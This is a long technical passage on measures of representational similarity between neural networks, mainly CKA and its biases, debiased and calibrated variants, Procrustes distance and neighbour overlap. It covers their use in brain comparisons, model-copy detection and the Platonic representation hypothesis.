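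The large response is real and CKA measured it correctly, but it was evidently unnecessary for the networks' accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20 percent of the layer's variance, which removed the blocks without lowering accuracy. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks, as expected if background colour caused them.

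### Similarity inherited from the input

CKA can also be high between networks that have not learned the same features. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier trained on correct labels with one trained to memorise random labels and with an untrained one. In the early layers, the first network had a high CKA with both of the others. Yet its filters looked quite different from theirs, and linear classifiers trained on the activations showed that the features were not equally useful.

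A likely reason is that all three networks process the same pictures. Early layers are only a few steps from the pixels, so images with similar pixels tend to get similar activations in any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat this as *confounding*, which in statistics means that a common cause makes two things look related.

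CKA can rate two randomised networks as more similar than two related trained ones. One experiment compared first-layer representations in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks randomised by adding strong noise to every weight had a CKA score of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and its copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although these two should share many learned features.

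Their remedy is to subtract the part of each kernel matrix that the input similarities can predict. If K⁰ is the kernel matrix of the raw inputs and K that of a layer, the corrected matrix is

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle},$$

where α̂ is the coefficient from an ordinary regression of the entries of K on those of K⁰. The result may have negative eigenvalues, which a valid kernel matrix cannot have, so Cui and colleagues remove them before computing CKA as usual. Rotating a layer or scaling it as a whole still has no effect on the score. With this correction, the randomised pair dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher.

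In a larger test, they compared each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet network and counted how many of the scores were clearly above those between randomised networks. In the fourth of ResNet-18's eight groups of layers, corrected CKA distinguished all 50 pairs from the randomised ones. Ordinary CKA distinguished none of them when the randomised networks were made by adding noise, and 28 percent when they were made by shuffling the weights. From the fifth group onwards, neither measure distinguished more than 4 percent. This test does not show whether the deeper layers of the two kinds of network really diverged or the correction stops helping there.

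Whether to make the correction depends on the question. Two layers that both preserve the input similarities exactly agree perfectly, but the subtraction leaves nothing to compare. That is acceptable if the question is what training added. But if the question is whether two layers arrange the same examples in the same way, a CKA of 0.99 may be the right answer, even for networks with random weights.

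### Training a network to produce a chosen heatmap

Davari and colleagues also showed that one can change a network's CKA heatmap almost at will. They took a trained classifier and trained it for 30 more epochs to reproduce its original outputs while making the CKA scores between its layers match a target heatmap. Whenever accuracy fell too far, an automatic rule reduced the weight of the heatmap goal.

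| Target for the linear CKA heatmap | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4 |
| All layers similar | 85.5 |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4 |
| Pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword | 85.3–85.7 |

The heatmaps closely resembled their targets, including the targets that were pictures. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images also hardly changed. It averaged 66.0 percent for the original network and 65.5 to 66.0 percent for the networks with similar or dissimilar layers. Wide networks given a narrow network's heatmap in the same way lost their blocks, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

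Some targets reduced accuracy more. Making all layers dissimilar lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 88.7 to 85.2 percent. With an RBF kernel whose bandwidth was 0.4 times the median distance, the same target lowered the classifier's accuracy from 85.9 to 81.7 percent.

In the network whose layers had all become similar, a group of images from a single category had moved away from all the other images in the last hidden layer. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, and it arose during training without anyone designing it.

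These experiments show that networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different CKA heatmaps, so a heatmap alone is poor evidence about behaviour. They don't show that heatmaps of ordinary networks are misleading, because a network optimised to produce a heatmap that looks like a goblin may not resemble one trained normally. The optimisation also held only the outputs fixed and changed the network's internal activations, which CKA is supposed to measure.

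Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on the work that uses it, and that some of the problematic transformations may not occur in many applications. They urge caution above all when the training procedure is unknown, as with publicly available pretrained models, and recommend using several measures together. The dominant images are a more serious concern than the goblin because they arose in ordinary training and affected a published finding.

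One can also argue that a measure should react to a large shift, because when a whole category moves far away from the others, a readout can pick it out with much smaller weights, making it easier to read from the layer. Soares and colleagues give an example with three tight clusters, where the third moves from near the first to near the second. A measure that considers only which examples are nearest neighbours still gives a perfect score, which they count as a failure.

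### Large coordinates in language models

Outlier coordinates in the residual stream can dominate CKA if they vary a lot between examples. *LastOPD* (2026) examined five language models and found that the largest coordinate's average size was 32 to 83 times that of the median one.

Such coordinates may explain a strange result in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026). The middle layers of untrained models looked more alike than those of trained models by both CKA and Procrustes distance. The paper attributes this to a few very large dimensions, which influence both measures more after training. If that is right, switching from CKA to Procrustes distance does not solve the problem.

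A common precaution is to delete the largest coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a model's activations on clean and altered text, removes the five coordinates with the highest variance on the clean text before computing CKA. *LastOPD* recomputes its heatmaps without the 1 percent of coordinates with the largest average size. Variance is the better criterion because centering already removes coordinates that are large but constant.

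Deleting the large coordinates makes the score sensitive to rotations. Deletion works only because the native basis is privileged, and it would achieve very little after a random rotation. Reporting the score both with and without these coordinates is therefore sensible, since a large difference between the two is informative.

### Measures that limit the influence of outliers

Another approach uses only the order of the distances and ignores their size. Soares and colleagues take three examples A, B and C and check whether both layers place the same one, B or C, closer to A. Their Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of all triplets for which this is true. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for unrelated layers, if ties are rare.

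Moving one example can affect only the triplets that contain it. With 10,000 examples, these are 0.03 percent of all triplets, so TSI can change by at most 0.0003 however far the example moves. In the corresponding case above, CKA fell from 1 to 0.0005. The drawback of this robustness is that TSI gives a reversal between two almost equal distances the same weight as one between a short distance and a long one.

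Soares and colleagues tested the guarantee on 1,000 random points and on 10,000 activations from a vision transformer. They moved 2 percent of the examples progressively further in random directions. CKA eventually fell almost to zero, while TSI stayed close to its guaranteed minimum, about 0.94 for the random points. Two measures based on nearest neighbours also fell almost to zero. Soares and colleagues attribute this to the measures' use of inner products to identify neighbours, which lets a single very long vector disrupt the neighbourhoods of many other examples.

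Neighbourhoods based on distances do not have this weakness. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, use them in a variant of CKA called manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA). A *manifold* here is a curved surface of few dimensions on which the data are assumed to lie. For each example i, MKA keeps only the k nearest neighbours and gives neighbour j the similarity

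$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-r_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where r_i is the distance to the nearest neighbour. All other similarities are zero. The nearest neighbour always gets a similarity of 1, and σ_i is chosen separately for each example so that every row of the matrix has the same sum. MKA then subtracts the row averages and computes a cosine, as CKA does, but does not center the columns. An isolated example cannot dominate, because its row has the same sum as every other row.

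Islam and colleagues repeated the experiment with two groups of points that move apart. CKA fell as the distance grew, even with a small bandwidth, while MKA settled at a higher, constant value. They also merged five concentric rings of points, one at a time, into one. MKA ranked the stages correctly for every number of neighbours they tried, but CKA with the usual bandwidth did not. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the blocks in the heatmap were much fainter with MKA and disappeared in the later layers.

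The artificial tests favour measures that focus on neighbourhoods, as MKA was designed to do. On a broader benchmark of trained networks, MKA had the best average rank on image models, but ordinary CKA clearly did best on language models, though that part of the benchmark covered only BERT and ALBERT on one data set. A simpler variant, which computes CKA with an RBF kernel over nearest neighbours only, did about as well as MKA overall and often better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out distant pairs, and little from MKA's more elaborate weighting of near ones.

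## How far do small samples inflate the score?

Two tables of unrelated random numbers can get a linear CKA score above 0.9 if they have many more columns (units) than rows (examples). This imbalance is common in real data. A brain scan can yield thousands of voxels for a few hundred pictures, and a language model may have 8,192 units per layer when a study uses only 200 prompts.

### Why unrelated layers seem to agree

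Suppose X and Y each have n examples and p units, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of an example with itself is a sum of p squares that average 1, so it is about p. The inner product of two different examples is a sum of p products that are negative as often as positive, so it averages 0 and has a typical size of √p. With 1,000 units, each Gram matrix has values near 1,000 on its diagonal and positive or negative values with a typical size of about 32 elsewhere.

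CKA multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry. Off the diagonal, the signs are unrelated and the products largely cancel. On the diagonal, all the products are about p², and they add up to np². The squared length of each matrix is np² from the diagonal plus about n²p from the rest, so

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

The expected score is 0.91 for 100 examples and 1,000 units, and 0.09 for 1,000 examples and 100 units. Centering hardly changes these values.

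Every example is similar to itself in any network, and this raises the CKA score even if the networks are otherwise unrelated. Adding examples reduces this effect because these self-comparisons fill only n of the n² entries in a Gram matrix. But two layers with 1,000 independent units each still need 19,000 examples to bring the expected score down to 0.05.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation for the score between unrelated layers with different widths p and q. With n samples, the score is roughly the square root of the product of p/(n+p) and q/(n+q). The paper compares a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Over that range, the approximate score rises from 0.07 to 0.71. A researcher who compares one brain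 region with several network layers could therefore find that the widest layer matches best, even if none of them is related to the brain region.

The units of real layers are correlated, so their width alone overstates the problem. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average score over all ways of shuffling one layer's rows, which is the *chance level* of the comparison:

$$\text{chance level}=\frac{\sqrt{d_X\,d_Y}}{n-1}$$

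Here d_X and d_Y are the effective dimensions of the two layers, computed from the n examples as in the theorem on shifted groups. If two layers each have 4,096 units and an effective dimension of 25 on 1,024 texts, their chance level is 0.02, compared with 0.80 if their units were independent.

The toy layers X and Y have effective dimensions of 1.47 and 2, so with four inputs their chance level is 0.57. We can check this by hand by considering all shuffles of Y's rows. A third of them keep A with B and C with D, and give the original score of 0.86. The others give 0.43, so the average is 0.57. A score of 0.86 from four inputs is therefore no evidence that X and Y are related.

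### Leaving out the diagonal

The usual correction removes each example's comparison with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the kernel matrices before centering, with their diagonals set to zero. Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC, the unnormalised part of CKA, that is correct on average for any number of examples above three:

$$\text{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

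The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries and adds them up. The other two do the centering without using any example twice in the same product. *Debiased CKA* replaces all three ordinary HSIC terms in the CKA formula with this estimator. Unlike ordinary CKA, debiased CKA can be negative. Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper.

For X and Y, debiased CKA is 1 when the inputs are matched correctly and also under the third of shuffles that keep the pairs together. It is −0.5 under all others, so the average over all shuffles is exactly 0, as it should be. But four inputs are still too few to distinguish a real match from a chance one. Shi and colleagues show that the standard deviation over shuffles is √(2/(n(n−3))), which is 0.71 for four inputs and 0.014 for 100.

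Murphy and colleagues used brain recordings of people looking at photographs of objects to show what difference the correction makes. The functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data, which track blood flow, covered 720 photographs. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record the brain's magnetic fields, covered 1,854. They compared both with the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, the second of which imitates the stages of the visual cortex. They then repeated every comparison twice, once with the brain responses shuffled so that they no longer matched the photographs and once with random numbers in place of the brain data.

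Ordinary CKA gave high scores even with random numbers. With real recordings, the score rose from layer to layer in both classifiers, but it rose in the same way after shuffling, so the rise alone is not evidence about the visual cortex. The correct order scored slightly higher than the shuffled one for fMRI, and there was no difference for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. With the correct order, it was small but positive for fMRI and zero for MEG.

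Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to the general structure of brain recordings, whatever the person is looking at. The formula for the chance level points to the effective dimension as the relevant property. Shuffling the rows does not change the effective dimension, and the average score after shuffling depends only on this dimension and the number of examples.

### Recording only some of the neurons

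Too few examples push ordinary CKA up, but recording too few neurons pushes debiased CKA down. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived the size of this error. If we record Q_X and Q_Y neurons from two large populations with effective dimensions γ_X and γ_Y, then approximately

$$\text{expected score}\approx\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}}.$$

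In one simulation, two populations were perfectly aligned and each had an effective dimension of 300. The formula gives 0.40 instead of 1 with 200 neurons recorded from each population, and 0.77 with 1,000.

Sampling too few neurons lowers CKA for a reason similar to the one behind the upward bias. The numerator compares neurons from one population with neurons from the other. The denominator compares each population with itself, which includes comparing every neuron with itself, and these perfect matches make it too large. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out these comparisons as well, and in the simulation it recovered the true value even from small samples of neurons. Anyone who records every unit of an artificial layer avoids this error, so it matters mainly for brains. But it can distort a comparison between models and brains, because it lowers the score more for brain regions with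 a higher effective dimension.

CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong and colleagues therefore studied a measure without the normalisation. *Centered kernel distance* (CKD) is the straight-line distance between two centered kernel matrices, whereas CKA is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CKD}^2=\text{HSIC}(K,K)+\text{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\text{HSIC}(K,L)$$

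For X and Y, this is 68 + 128 − 2 × 80 = 36, before dividing by the numbers of examples and units. CKD² has an unbiased estimator that corrects for sampling both examples and neurons. With M examples, and with N_X and N_Y neurons from the two systems, the variance of this estimator is at most

$$C\left[\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right],\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y},$$

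where C is a constant that depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The number of dimensions along which the inputs vary doesn't appear in ε, so a comparison on natural photographs does not need vastly more data than one on simple patterns.

The bound can also help in planning experiments. With 100 pictures and 100 neurons per system, ε is 0.03. Showing 10,000 pictures to the same neurons lowers it only to 0.02, while using 300 pictures and 300 neurons per system lowers it to 0.01. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of pictures and neurons about equal. They confirmed the predicted pattern in trained image classifiers and in recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys.

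However, CKD depends on scale. If we double all of X's activations, the squared distance between X and its doubled copy is 612, which is 17 times the squared distance between X and Y. The same dependence made HSIC do poorly in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. Xiong and colleagues list this as a limitation and don't claim that CKD is the better measure in general. Their argument against normalising concerns how well one can estimate a score from limited data, and it doesn't settle whether that score answers the researcher's question.

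### Identifying a copied language model

Someone who copies a language model's weights can fine-tune or prune the copy to hide where it came from. REEF, a method for detecting such copies, computes CKA between the suspect model and the original on 200 prompts and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the two are unrelated. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether CKA can support that conclusion.

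In one study, linear CKA for two unrelated random tables with n = 200 rows and p = 8,192 columns was 0.976, exactly as p/(n+p) predicts. Debiased CKA was 0.001. The correction was not enough for seven pretrained models from different families, none derived from another. Their debiased CKA still ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69.

The final test added the instruction-tuned version of each model and compared all 14 at layer 18. The average for unrelated pairs was 0.718 with ordinary CKA and 0.646 with debiased CKA. For a model and its instruction-tuned version, the averages were 0.843 and 0.801. Small samples therefore explain only about 0.07 of the similarity between unrelated models. The two groups overlapped even with debiased CKA. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version.

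Tang and colleagues advocate a competing method, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer, so they had a reason to look for failures. But the two groups' scores clearly overlap, so no threshold can separate them.

Some of the similarity between unrelated models exists before training, since the same seven architectures with random weights had an average debiased CKA of 0.46. Part of that probably comes from the shared inputs, as it does for untrained image classifiers. Training raised the average to 0.69. More training data does not always make networks more alike. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026), separately trained networks agreed least when the training set was about the largest they could still fit exactly.

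### The Platonic hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that such similarity is part of a general trend. They claimed that vision models and language models measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways as the models grow. Their explanation is that the same world produces both pictures and texts, so good models of either should represent it similarly.

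Their test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model the captions, so each picture and its caption counted as one example. The main measure was *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each example i, let N_k^X(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in X, and N_k^Y(i) the corresponding set in Y. The overlap is

$$\text{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

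Wolfram and Schein counted neighbours in the same way when they compared language models. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison and found an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, which means they shared an average of 1.35 of ten neighbours. The chance level is k/(n − 1), or 0.01. According to Koepke and colleagues, Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA. Later studies still cited rising CKA scores as evidence of convergence.

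### Comparing the score with shuffled pairs

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. Larger models are usually wider, which can raise the chance level of CKA. In this test, the layers had between 0.19 and 8 units per example. If the units were independent, the chance level would range from 0.16 to 0.89.

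Larger models are also deeper, and Huh and colleagues had reported the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. The highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected excess grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This growth is slow, but it adds to the effect of width.

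Their remedy, *null calibration*, measures how high the reported score would be if pictures and captions did not belong together. They shuffle the captions and apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model. Then they recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and note the highest. After many repetitions, 200 in their simulations, they put the highest scores from all the shuffles in order together with the real one, T. The value at the 95th percentile becomes the threshold τ, and the calibrated score is

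$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score no higher than the threshold becomes 0, while perfect agreement stays at 1. The toy layers X and Y get a calibrated score of 0 because a third of the shuffles also reach 0.86. The method works for any similarity measure. In simulations with unrelated data, it detected similarity in at most about 5 percent of cases, as intended.

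Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the score and the language model's capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
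| CKNNA, a form of CKA restricted to near neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap keeps its trend because its chance level depends only on k and n, so it is 1 percent for both narrow and wide models. Gröger and colleagues also computed CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which compares the distances between near neighbours, and found no alignment after calibration. They concluded that better models agree more on which examples are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, since two models that agree on all distances also agree on all neighbours.

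The table leaves some room for doubt. A correlation of 0.45 is much lower than 0.86, but it isn't zero. The 204 pairs also come from 17 vision models and only 12 language models, so they amount to far fewer than 204 independent observations.

Phillip Isola, senior author on the Platonic paper, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the community considers the hypothesis obvious and the other half "obviously wrong", and that his group was happy with that response. He spoke before the calibration results appeared, and Huh's group does not seem to have published a reply to them.

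### Other reasons for a vanishing trend

Shi and colleagues argue in reply that the contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap need not be between global and local structure. CKA also responds to changes that leave every neighbour in place. Suppose we pull all the distances in a layer towards a common value while keeping their order. Each example then has the same k nearest neighbours as before, for every k. But as the distances become almost equal, CKA between the layer and its distorted copy approaches √(d/(n−1)), where d is the layer's effective dimension and n is the number of examples. For an effective dimension of 10 and 1,001 examples, this is 0.1.

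Training can produce such distortions. Shi and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of learning from matched pairs, that two common training objectives lead to different distances between examples but keep those distances in the same order. Two networks could therefore place every pair of examples in the same order of similarity and still get a low CKA score.

This could produce the contrast, but it didn't in the pretrained models, where most of the disagreement was in the order of the distances. For 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, Shi and colleagues predicted one model's squared distances from the other's. A curve that only had to preserve the order of the distances did hardly better than a straight line, reducing the mismatch by a median of about 0.1 percent or less.

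They found a more likely cause in the calibration. The threshold τ follows the layers with the highest chance level, which are those with the highest effective dimension. These need not be the layers that agree best. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and a large one has 0.70 and 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the order is reversed even though the large model's best layers agree more. Shi and colleagues measured the trend of CKA with model size in four families of language models, as a rank correlation averaged over the vision models:

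| Language models | Parameters | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the Pythia family, the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of the parameters and the threshold by only 0.006, so the score still rose with model size after calibration. In the other three families, the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. Shi and colleagues could forecast the thresholds from each model's activations before comparing it with any other. They used these forecasts and the raw scores to make 382 predictions about which of two model pairs would score higher after calibration, and all were correct.

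When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept the same sign as the raw one in all four families. On this evidence, the vanished trend doesn't rule out global convergence. But choosing the best pair of layers doesn't fully explain why the trend vanished. For LLaMA-1, they also calibrated every pair of layers separately before taking the highest score. They predicted that the trend would keep its sign, but it reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contribute only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

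A more basic problem is that both measures can depend on how extreme activations are handled. Huh and colleagues capped them before rescaling every example's vector to length 1. After subtracting the chance level, the BLOOMZ trends at mid-depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with the cap, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. A few outlier values could determine whether larger models appear to converge or diverge, at least in this family.

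### Neighbours, distances and scale

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether the contrast is between local and global structure. Neighbour overlap depends only on which examples belong together, while CKA uses the size of the similarities. To separate this difference from the local-global one, the paper uses a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It counts the links that two models' *minimum spanning trees* have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n examples with the smallest total length.

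This count rose with model capability even after calibration. You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that falls as the two models disagree more about its length. Stricter weighting flattened the trend for both neighbours and trees. They concluded that models converge on relations at both scales but much less on distances.

The stricter settings, however, give little weight to links whose lengths differ even slightly between the two models. If a link is 10 percent longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 in the most tolerant setting but 0.00007 in the middle one. Two models could therefore agree on distances to within a few percent and still score close to zero, so the trend's disappearance is weak evidence against a looser agreement on distances.

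The spanning tree is also less global than it seems. Every such tree contains the link from each example to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 percent of the links shared by a vision model and a language model. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but it is unclear whether that number grows with model size.

Koepke and colleagues question whether ten neighbours out of 1,024 are local. Ten is about 1 percent of the collection, so the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may just be other vehicles. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model may be a caption that mentions the same make of car. Both are reasonable neighbours, but they no longer match. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million examples instead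 of 1,024, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they set k to 1 percent of the collection instead.

They infer that images and texts share only coarse categories. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that vanished are two measurements of the same coarse overlap. They also find that this overlap stops rising for recent, stronger language models.

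Shi and colleagues object that a fixed k is not comparable across collection sizes, because the tenth neighbour is much closer in a larger collection. This change of scale causes at least part of the fall in overlap. But their own measurements show that overlap does not have to fall as the collection grows. When they enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap at k = 10 between a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap hardly changed for two copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained from different random starts, and pairs of vision models were in between. Models can therefore agree on fine distinctions between examples, but in this test the vision models mostly did not agree with the language models on them.

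## Which measures track what networks do?

CKA, CCA and neighbour overlap can rank the same pairs of networks differently, and arguments about which transformations to ignore have not settled which ranking to trust. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) instead argue for a standard based on network behaviour, where the distance between two representations should be large if the difference affects what the networks can do and small if it doesn't. In statistical testing, these two requirements are called *sensitivity* and *specificity*, respectively.

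They tested five measures: linear CKA, three versions of CCA, and Procrustes distance. PWCCA, which weights the canonical correlations, did far better than the other two versions of CCA, so the results below leave those two out.

### Procrustes distance

We can compute Procrustes distance, the distance left after the best rotation, without searching for that rotation:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

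The bars with a star mean the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the table of inner products between the units of X and those of Y. In the four-input example, this table has 8 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum is 12. The squared activations sum to 10 for X and 16 for Y, which gives √(10 + 16 − 2 × 12) = 1.41.

Ding and colleagues first scale each layer to length 1, so its overall size doesn't affect the distance. The distance is then √(2 − 2s), where s is a normalised similarity. For X and Y, s is 12/√(10 × 16), or about 0.95, so the distance is about 0.32.

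The normalised similarity lies between CCA and CKA in how much weight it gives to large components. We can see this from the earlier example of two layers that each have one component with a variance of 100 and 50 components with a variance of 1:

| Measure | Only the large component matches | Only the 50 small components match |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.67 | 0.33 |
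| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.005 |

CCA counts all 51 components equally, Procrustes similarity weights them by their variance, and linear CKA weights them by the square of their variance.

Procrustes distance also obeys the *triangle inequality*, which means that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. The quantity 1 − CKA can violate it. Suppose layers A, B and C have one unit each, and the correlations between the units are 0.866 for A and B, 0.866 for B and C, and 0.5 for A and C. Then 1 − CKA is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the detour from A to C through B has length 0.5, which is shorter than the direct route. The Procrustes distances are 0.52, 0.52 and 1, so the detour has length 1.04, which is longer than the direct route.

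The triangle inequality matters for sorting many networks into groups. If networks A and C are both close to B, a clustering algorithm may put all three into one group. The inequality guarantees that A and C can't be far apart.

Violations occur in real data. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* used 1 − s as the distance between 48 regions of the mouse brain, and 17 of the 1,128 pairs violated the inequality. In the first layers of a large collection of image networks, about 10 percent of pairs did. Using the angle whose cosine is s (18 degrees for X and Y) as the distance removes the violations. The cluster trees of brain regions built from the two distances were only about 85 percent similar.

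Ding and colleagues use the squared Procrustes distance, which can violate the triangle inequality too. But their results rely only on how distances rank, and squaring doesn't change the ranking.

### Random starts and deleted components

Before measuring behaviour on a large scale, Ding and colleagues ran two simpler checks on BERT, an early transformer for text. In one, they trained BERT from different random starts and compared every layer of one network with every layer of itself and of another. Under PWCCA, layer 7 was further from layer 7 of the other network than from any layer of its own, so the random start affected the score more than layer depth did. Linear CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance made this distinction only for layers four or five steps apart.

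For the other check, they deleted a layer's principal components one at a time, smallest first. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance to the original layer exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from different random starts. To see how much useful information the layer had lost, they trained a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The probe predicted whether a film review was positive or negative, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With BERT's last layer intact, the probe was right 80 percent of the time.

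| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did poorly because it gives the smallest components almost no weight. By contrast, deleting only the largest component lowered CKA to 0.27 in an experiment in *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026).

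### Correlation with accuracy

The two checks assume that random starts don't matter and that deleted components do. To avoid these assumptions, Ding and colleagues compared distances directly with differences in accuracy. They collected representations that varied in some respect, such as depth or random start, and took the most accurate one as the reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly.

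They did this for 30,480 examples in total. Some tests used the accuracy of linear probes, and others used the accuracy of the whole network on *out-of-distribution* data, which differ systematically from the training data. They could not compute PWCCA for the image classifiers, which used a small design called ResNet-14, because their layers had more units than there were images.

| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
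|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: random start and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: random start and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: random start and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning run | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning run | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
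| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning run | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: random start and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: random start and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: random start | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes distance because it did consistently well, while CKA and PWCCA each fell behind on some tests. Procrustes distance came first or second in every test on BERT, but its average over this handful of tests was only slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On images, CKA was slightly better on both probes.

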